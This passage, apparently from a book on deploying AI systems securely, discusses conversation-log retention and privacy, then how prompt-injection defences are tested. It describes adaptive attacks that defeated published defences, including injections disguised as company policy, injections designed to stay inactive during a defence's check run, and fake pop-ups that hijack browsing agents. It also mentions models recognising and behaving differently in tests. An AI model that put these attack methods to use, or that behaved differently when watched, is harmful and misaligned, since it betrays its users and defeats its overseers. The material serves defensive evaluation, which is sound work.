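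OpenAI appealed, calling the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). OpenAI still had to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts and keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October, it said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining April to September data.

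Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search for their articles. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), describes a further dispute over a sample of 20 million chats that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had allegedly removed so much from the chats that the court called the sample unusable.

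OpenAI's deletion terms had always made an exception for legal requirements, so the order did not violate their wording. But a user who read "deleted within 30 days" could not have known that a copyright case between two companies would suspend that promise for more than four months. An operator should state the exception next to the promise and assume that a court may order it to keep any data it stores.

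### Reducing what a record exposes

An operator can start by collecting less data. The email assistant's harness needs to store the exact text of the delivery notice, because a stranger wrote it. For a colleague's email, it could store only the message's number in the mailbox and a hash, a short code calculated from the text. An investigator could then fetch the original with the user's permission and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. However, the evidence would be gone if the user had deleted the email, or if an attacker had taken over the colleague's account and removed it.

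The next step is to replace names, addresses and other identifiers with codes. An address should always get the same code, so that the operator can still notice 40 assistants writing to one new address. Ordinary hashes are too weak for this because a thief could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in minutes and look for matches. The software should therefore include a secret key in the calculation and store that key separately.

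Finding the identifiers is the harder part. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that does this and that operators can run themselves, according to *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*. OpenAI (2025) says the model can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. It can still miss text that identifies someone without naming them, like the earlier message about chemotherapy.

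Encryption with separate keys protects the text that remains. OpenAI offers business customers a version called envelope encryption, which works in general as follows:

1. The operator's software creates a data key and encrypts the record with it.
2. A key service controlled by the customer encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves that service.
3. The operator stores the encrypted record with the encrypted data key and discards the readable data key.
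4. To read the record later, the software must ask the customer's service to decrypt the data key. The customer can refuse.

A thief who copies only the encrypted store can't read the records. If the customer destroys the master key, every copy of the record becomes unreadable, including backups. But the operator's software needs permission to request decryption, so an attacker who takes over the running software may be able to read records.

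Operators need a separate record of staff access to users' conversations. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and every access goes into a log they cannot alter. Someone outside the group should read that log regularly, because a reviewer who browses private chats may otherwise go unnoticed.

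Operators should delete recorded conversations automatically on a fixed date. They also have to delete the copies in backups and search indexes, and any that staff exported during an investigation.

Finally, an operator can keep flagged exchanges longer than the rest. The service from the earlier calculation handles 10 million exchanges a day and raises about 5,900 alarms, of which 900 are real. If it keeps flagged exchanges for two years, it will eventually hold about 4.3 million of them, including 3.65 million harmless ones. If it kept everything for that long, it would hold 7.3 billion. But people in the harmless flagged exchanges lose early deletion because of a classifier's mistake, and the 100 attacks a day that the classifier misses are still deleted on the normal date. The operator can fix the first problem by reviewing alarms promptly and deleting false ones as soon as someone clears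 them.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Staff who want to know how people use a system seldom need individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to show analysts patterns across many of them. It works in six steps:

1. A small model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
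2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups.
4. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads sample summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
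6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In the third step, k-means places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μᵢ is the centre of its group. Analysts then see a map of the groups, such as one for debugging code, with broader categories above them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

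In a privacy test of 5,000 conversations, a model scored text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, so it could have missed a few leaks.

This test measured accidental leaks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections like these can still leak private information when they have no formal guarantee. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that outside auditors had failed to reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues do not think the audit rules out the problem they found.

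Clio also loses detail. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the right broad topic, but its summaries of long conversations sometimes left out user requests. The minimum group size hides rare events, including a single case of extreme misuse. If the minimum were 50 accounts, Clio would either omit the 40 hijacked email assistants or merge them into a larger group of accounts sending ordinary mail.

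For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. In this mode, Clio exposed a network of accounts that used Claude to generate keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. The favourable privacy results do not apply to these runs, where privacy depends on restricting who can see the output.

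### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*Urania* (2025) describes the first system to summarise chatbot conversations with differential privacy, the mathematical bound explained earlier for training. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the system groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, adds random noise to the size of each group, and drops groups that appear too small. It then counts keywords in each group, again with noise, and a language model writes the group's description from the released keywords alone.

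Privacy at this stage does not depend on the language model withholding private details, because the model never receives a conversation. Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, nothing anyone does with the released keywords can weaken the guarantee. In Clio, by contrast, privacy depends on models following instructions to omit private details.

The guarantee makes descriptions less detailed, since they can draw only on words that several conversations share. It also covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations in the data, just as the guarantee in training is weaker for a phone number that appears in many sequences. *Urania* leaves protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

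Neither system removes the need to protect the original logs. *Urania*'s noise limits what readers of the published summaries can learn, but the operator still has the conversations, and a court can still order it to keep them.

### What the main providers keep

Anthropic keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them (*How long do you store my data?*), while Google keeps them for up to 18 months by default (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep data from business customers of their APIs for shorter periods, as set out in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's data controls for developers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the stricter 30-day rule. Google may apply different terms to work and school accounts.

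| Service | Normal period | What the provider may keep longer | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Data needed for legal or security reasons | June 2025, updated October 2025 |
| Claude, consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats used for training, up to 5 years; flagged chats, 2 years; their safety scores, 7 years | Undated |
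| Gemini, consumers | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs | Data needed by law or to prevent harm; files and some other items until the customer deletes them | Undated |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years; their safety scores, 7 years | Undated |
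| Claude API, covered models | At least 30 days | Data under safety investigation or needed by law | In force since 9 June 2026; extended to Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

The longer retention periods matter most to users who think they have deleted something. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read even after the user deletes them, though it disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic can keep a safety score for five years after deleting the flagged text, and without the text nobody could check whether the score was right.

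### What "zero retention" leaves out

Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as storing no customer data after the model returns its answer, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results. Customers need Anthropic's approval for this arrangement, which covers only certain products.

OpenAI's zero-retention option also needs approval and has several exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. Some features still store data, such as a background mode that holds answers for about ten minutes, and outside tools have separate data rules. OpenAI can also withdraw a model from zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content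 and have people read it. A business that promises its clients that nobody will read their data has to account for this possibility.

Both companies are now trying to monitor for misuse without holding the content themselves. OpenAI previewed its Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. It keeps prompts and answers on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

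Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, about two weeks later. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and alerts go to their own staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention in the meantime. The 30-day rule is still the default for covered models, although the title of Willing's report suggests that it has gone.

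These designs move the records out of the developer's reach, but the customer then holds evidence that may concern its own employees. If someone in the company is misusing the model, the person investigating the alert may be a colleague. OpenAI can still act on the alert's category and severity, but without the text it cannot easily tell a real attack from a false alarm. Neither announcement explains how the monitoring would connect one attacker's activity at two customers.

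### What data protection law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log whenever someone can link its contents to a person. The GDPR still applies if the operator replaces names with codes but holds the key. The operator needs a legal basis for keeping the log, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Google relies on this basis to detect fraud and abuse in Gemini, and to process data about other people who appear in a user's emails but have no agreement with Google.

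The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires the operator to state why it collects data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. The operator therefore cannot assume it may use logs kept to investigate attacks to train a model or assess employees. The storage limitation principle allows it to keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the operator must be able to justify the one it chooses.

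A duty to keep logs can supply part of that justification. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems gives way where data protection law provides otherwise, and it does not require every part of a record to contain full text. An assistant that sorts job applications could divide its records as follows:

| Part of the record | Purpose | Possible period |
|---|---|---|
| Times, tool calls, versions and safety scores, with codes for people | Meet the logging duty and reconstruct events | 6 months |
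| Full text of applications and answers | Investigate recent incidents | 30 days |
| Complete record of a flagged run | Investigate the alarm | Until the case closes |
| Source of each note in the assistant's memory | Trace planted notes | As long as the note exists |

The periods are only examples. If six months of coded events would not show why the assistant rejected a group of applicants, the operator may need to keep more of the text and restrict access to it more tightly.

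People can also ask the operator to give them a copy of their data or to delete it. The operator may refuse to delete what a law requires it to keep or what it needs for a legal claim, but this does not entitle it to keep the rest. To answer either request, it has to find the person's entries, so it needs the key that links the codes to people for as long as it keeps the coded log.

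## Testing defences and stating what the tests show

An operator that has set up filters, permissions and logs still needs to know how well they would withstand a determined attacker. The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of known attacks. If an operator tested its email assistant on 500 published prompt injections and four succeeded, it would report an attack success rate of 0.8%.

That number is probably too low. The people who wrote those injections aimed them at older systems, and the model's developer may have trained it on the same collection. Real attackers also choose their injections instead of drawing them at random from a list. If the delivery notice fails, the stranger can reword the white paragraph and try again. A 1% error rate in a spelling corrector is fine for nearly everyone because nobody goes looking for the errors, but an attacker does look for the inputs that a defence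 misses.

A fixed list of attacks can still show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. To find out how well a system resists a capable attacker, testers need an adaptive evaluation, in which they know how the defence works and keep adjusting their attacks to it. Cryptographers have likewise assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design.

### Twelve defences attacked again

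In October 2025, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied this standard to 12 published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had measured attack success rates near zero.

All the attacks used the same basic loop. The attacker proposes several texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the scores to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: they calculated changes to the text from the model's internals, trained a second model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, had a language model vary the most successful texts, and held an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose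 the method they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds text to the prompt that a program has optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
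| StruQ | Trains the model to separate prompt from data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text with a classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
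| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static tests can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is to attack. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, but the adaptive search raised the success rate to 96% in the same simulated environment. Chen and colleagues later found nearly the same gap with another model and other attacks, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one team's methods.

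The detectors failed because many successful injections looked like routine business. One presented a harmful step as part of a new company policy. A detector that flagged such text would also flag a lot of genuine office mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but combining several did not stop the adaptive attacks.

MELON's results show how attackers can benefit from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent normally, then again with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text. Attackers who knew about the second run could write injections that did nothing during it.

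The rates in the table don't rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on tasks similar to those its designers had used. They also gave the attacker advantages that a stranger sending email would lack. For example, the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. An operator can conclude that a near-zero success rate for standard attacks is poor evidence of security, but not that 96% of the hostile emails its users receive will work.

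### Why people still find what programs miss

The human competitors produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a subset of cases that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, as a group, in 100%. An operator whose attack software finds no successful attacks therefore shouldn't assume that none exist.

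Automated attacks against language models are also expensive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one of the attacks on StruQ described earlier, normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token string. Testers who use fewer queries to save money are testing the defence against a weaker attack.

Scoring can also go wrong, because many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and hostile text can manipulate that model too. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. In tests of agents, an operator can often avoid the problem by checking the outcome directly, such as whether a message reached the attacker's address.

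### Results for newer defences

Defences have improved since then. SecPO limited attackers to a 13.3% success rate, even with up to 800 tries per task, although its designers chose the attacks. A November 2026 study of agents that browse the web had less encouraging results.

For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 pages that imitated ten real websites, including Amazon and the BBC. A pop-up on each page asked the agent to prove it was human, sign in or grant a permission. The wording was ordinary, but the button led to a download, a fake sign-in form or a permission page under the attacker's control. The address behind the button did not appear on the screen.

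The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up in response to the defence's output. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's goal before the defence raised an alarm.

| Type of agent | What it sees | Defence set-ups | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent | Screenshots only | 10 | 91.87% |
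| Browser-use agent | Screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields | 11 | 91.99% |

The defences included WARD. In its designers' own test, attackers with ten attempts per page had got past it on only 3% to 6% of pages. In the new test, the attacks succeeded on an average of 91.99% of pages across the eleven browser-use set-ups. That average doesn't show WARD's own result, but WARD must have failed on at least about 12% of pages, even if the attacks always beat the other ten set-ups.

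The study's test conditions were harsher than ordinary browsing in some respects. The attacker could read the defence's explanations, and typing any text into the fake sign-in form counted as a success, even if it wasn't a real password. But Zhang and colleagues found that pages tuned to beat one agent worked on others unchanged. An attacker could therefore tune a page against their own agent and need only one visit from the real target.

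### How small risks add up over many attempts

Published success rates often describe a single attempt. The formula used earlier for private facts that slip into messages also gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, where p is the chance for each:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. To keep an attacker with 800 attempts below a 1% chance of success, the operator would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about one in 80,000 per attempt.

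An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. The stranger who sent the delivery notice to 5,000 users hijacked 40 assistants, a success rate of 0.8%, which is the same as the reassuring result from the list of 500 injections.

But attempts are often not independent. Suppose one task in 100 is always open to hijacking and the other 99 never are. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on the same task will either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than if the attempts were independent, because later attempts are more likely to work.

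Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, provides a real example. According to VentureBeat, an attack on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. It probably rose more slowly because some tasks were easy to hijack and others very hard, so most of the later attempts went into the hard ones.

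An operator should measure attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later figures from the first. The calculation is still a useful warning when only the figure for one attempt exists.

### What a score of zero can support

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. That doesn't show that the true success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If each independent attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

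p = 3 / n

If every attack in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time. With 100 failed attacks, the bound is about 3%. An operator that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

CapLite, the defence that fixes its list of actions before reading any tool result, had no successful attacks in 13,935 trials, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.02%. But the trials were split across 15 models, with 929 for each. For an operator that runs only one of these models and doesn't assume they are all equally secure, the bound is about 0.3%. Even at a rate of 0.02%, an attacker with 800 independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once.

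The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. An attack using a fake finished answer failed on all 208 of StruQ's test tasks with Llama, which gave a bound of about 1.4% for that attack. An automated search succeeded on 58% of the same tasks. The first result was correct but didn't help predict the second. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because the attacker chooses the kind of attack.

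### Comparing developers' figures

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection and jailbreaks with most major models. Besides the Opus figures, the table below includes results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a summary of Anthropic's card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the GPT-6 Sol results come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI itself published the GPT-6 Astra figure.

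| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Injection, coding agent, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection, agent that operates a screen, 1 attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Adaptive injection, coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
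| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct injection by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Jailbreaks that seek forbidden help with hacking | 8.5% not refused |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The table can't show which company's models are safer, because the tests differ too much. Results for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had and whether safeguards were on. An operator that relied on the coding result when deploying a screen-operating agent would underestimate the risk.

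Indirect injection, the kind in the delivery notice, succeeded much more often than direct injection against OpenAI's models. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. An article that leads with "99.99% robust" is reporting the result for direct injection, which matters less to an email assistant.

The low direct rate for GPT-5.6 Sol reflects a real improvement, but it partly measures how well the model learned to resist one particular attacker. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training, and reports that this made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks.

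Anthropic's 0.41% is a big improvement on the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, but its meaning depends on what was counted. If it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more secure. Operators should ask the developer which of the two a figure measures before relying on it.

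Tests by outsiders are easier to trust because the developer didn't write them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

A result for an older version does not carry over to its successor, and both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

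### Red teams and bug bounties

In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving these testers full details of the defences. If testers spend most of their week discovering that the harness blocks mail to new addresses, they have little time left to look for a way around that rule.

A small operator that can't organise a competition for 500 people can still have the staff who built a defence spend a day trying to break it by hand, since they usually know where it is weakest. They should attack the whole product, including its connectors, approval screens and memory, because a harmless flaw in one part may become dangerous in combination with another. For the email assistant, the goal could be to get one invented bank statement to an outside address by any route.

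A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It attracts people with more varied skills than a hired team and costs little when they find nothing. If the bounty pays only for a universal jailbreak, as some of Anthropic's programmes for its classifiers did, few people will spend time on an attack that makes the system forward one user's mail. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the system is secure, that the reward is too small or that someone else pays more for the weaknesses.

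The operator has to reproduce every report it receives. When a researcher published supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, so it would have been more convincing if an outside reviewer with access to the same examples had confirmed it.

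A report on any of these exercises should state how many people took part, how long they worked, what they knew and what counted as a success. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether "our red team found no serious problems" describes a thorough test or a few hours' work by two people.

### Testing again after every change

Test results for one model may not hold for its successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the boundaries for refusing high-risk requests in both GPT-6.2 models after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Before that adjustment, the new models were more capable than their predecessors but easier to jailbreak.

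The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before the model's release on 17 November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the outer classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers again off, the updated variant refused every request in that test.

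Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused the same requests throughout. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have missed that one layer had almost stopped working. Users would have been no worse off that day, but little else would have stopped anyone who later found a way past the classifiers. Operators should therefore test each defence with the others switched off, then test them together.

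The email assistant's operator can run a short set of tests after every change to the assistant's prompt, tools or permissions, and a full adaptive evaluation after a change of model. The operator also has to watch for changes made by others, such as an update by the developer or a mail tool that returns new fields.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. An invented mailbox with three messages and a sender called "attacker" is easy to recognise as a test. Test mailboxes should look like real ones, with months of routine correspondence.

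### Making a safety case

A test result is more useful as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case includes a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the events that would void it. Industries such as rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

Here is a short invented one for the email assistant.

| Part | Content |
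|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger's email cannot make the assistant send private mail to an address that the user has neither written to before nor approved |
| Evidence | Code checks every recipient before the mail tool runs; 3,000 adaptive injections produced no such message; two testers who knew the rule failed to get around it in a week |
| Assumptions | The list of known addresses is accurate; the approval screen shows the real recipient; the user reads it; the assistant has no other way to send data out |
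| Events that void it | A new tool or a new way to display links and pictures; a change to the address rule; a successful theft; a report that users approve requests without reading them |

The claim is deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover a false summary, a deleted message or a leak to someone the user already knows. No test could support a claim as broad as "the assistant is secure against prompt injection".

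The evidence also has to fit the claim. The code is the reason the theft should be impossible, and the 3,000 injections check that the code works in the real product. Both are needed because the code could contain a bug and the tests could miss an attack. EchoLeak would have broken this case's assumptions, because Copilot could leak data through a picture's address without having permission to send mail.

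A model update would invalidate the test results but not the rule, so the operator could keep the assistant running while repeating the tests. A new browsing tool would undermine the claim itself, so the operator should revise the case before switching the tool on.

The operator should also decide before testing what result would make it withdraw the claim. Otherwise, it can always find a reason to accept a slightly worse number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological tests. The scores rose, but Anthropic judged that they had not crossed its next threshold, and Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have.

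### What an outside reviewer can find

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. This risk differs from manipulation through a stranger's email, but the report shows the kind of argument that an outside reviewer can check. The argument has the form of a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations.

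One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four separate arguments support this claim, though each alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a flaw. But if models can recognise when they are being tested, that could undermine more than one of these arguments at once, and Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations.

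People can easily miss a shared flaw of this kind in an argument they wrote. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but the company's own model cannot replace an independent reviewer.

A reviewer's findings also depend on the material it receives. SecureBio could notice the weak layer in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI supplied a variant with the outer classifiers turned off. An operator that hires a reviewer should hand over the failed tests, the missed alarms and the logs of real incidents, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A reviewer that receives only the finished safety case can check its reasoning but cannot discover what the operator left out.

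## Why some exploitable loopholes remain

An operator can test every layer of its system, show a reviewer all the failures, and still leave exploitable loopholes. Some are faults in the ordinary code around the model, which programmers can fix once they find them. Others are mistakes in the rules themselves, which the code follows perfectly even where they differ from what their writers intended. The hardest to remove involve deception, because an honest request and a hostile one can look identical to the assistant.

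### Why no tool can check every program

The safety case for the email assistant relied on code that checks every recipient. No tool can determine, for every program, whether it could ever send private mail to a stranger, though a cautious operator might want one. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

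Suppose the tool in the mail example existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed environment, where P can't send anything, and then sends a private message to a stranger if P finishes. The new program sends the message exactly when P finishes, so the tool's answer would reveal whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

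Despite Rice's theorem, it is possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and the few lines of code that check a recipient are a good candidate. A program analyzer can also handle every program by rejecting any it can't show to be safe, if its users accept that it will reject some safe ones. CapLite takes the same approach by blocking any tool it cannot classify.

### What a proof covers

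The kernel of an operating system is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can defeat every sandbox on top of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the code of a small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, meets its specification.

The specification describes in formal logic what each kernel operation may do. Unlike tests, which cover only the runs that somebody tried, the proof covers every possible run of the C code. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also rule out several common kinds of error in the kernel, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

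The proof still depends on the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, worked correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output at moderate optimisation levels.

| Part | What supports confidence in it |
|---|---|
| C code | Machine-checked proof |
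| Output of the compiler and linker | Automatic verification at moderate optimisation levels |
| Handwritten assembler, boot code and cache management | Careful review by people |
| Hardware | An assumption that it works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it |
| Information that leaks through timing | Nothing, because the proof does not cover it |

People easily read too much into the word "verified". Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, because the proofs hold only for certain configurations. Building on a verified configuration doesn't make the whole system secure either, because its designers still have to set the system up correctly and verify the other critical parts.

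If the email assistant's sandbox ran on a verified seL4 configuration, a hijacked agent could not escape through a fault in the proved code, but it could still forward private mail with the mail tool the operator gave it. The operator could also have the recipient check proved correct, but not the model's decisions, because a proof needs a formal specification and nobody has written one for an instruction like "answer anything urgent".

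### Finding faults faster than people repair them

Most of the software around a model has no proof, and AI has made its faults much easier to find. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security vulnerabilities and publishes a running count. The table shows the count on 2 November 2026, after a year of searching.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
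| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report the findings. The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so false alarms are not the main obstacle. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

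Repair is even slower. Maintainers had released patches for about 12% of the reported vulnerabilities. That share should rise, since some reports were only days old, but a patch protects operators only after they install it.

Operators confine agents with sandboxes and allow-lists, which are only as reliable as the software they depend on. The published findings include faults in this kind of software. A high-severity fault in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, could let a machine write outside its permitted memory on the host. A fault in runc, which starts the closed-off environments called containers, allowed a container to write to the host's files. A critical fault in wolfSSL, an encryption library, let attackers forge certificates for any host.

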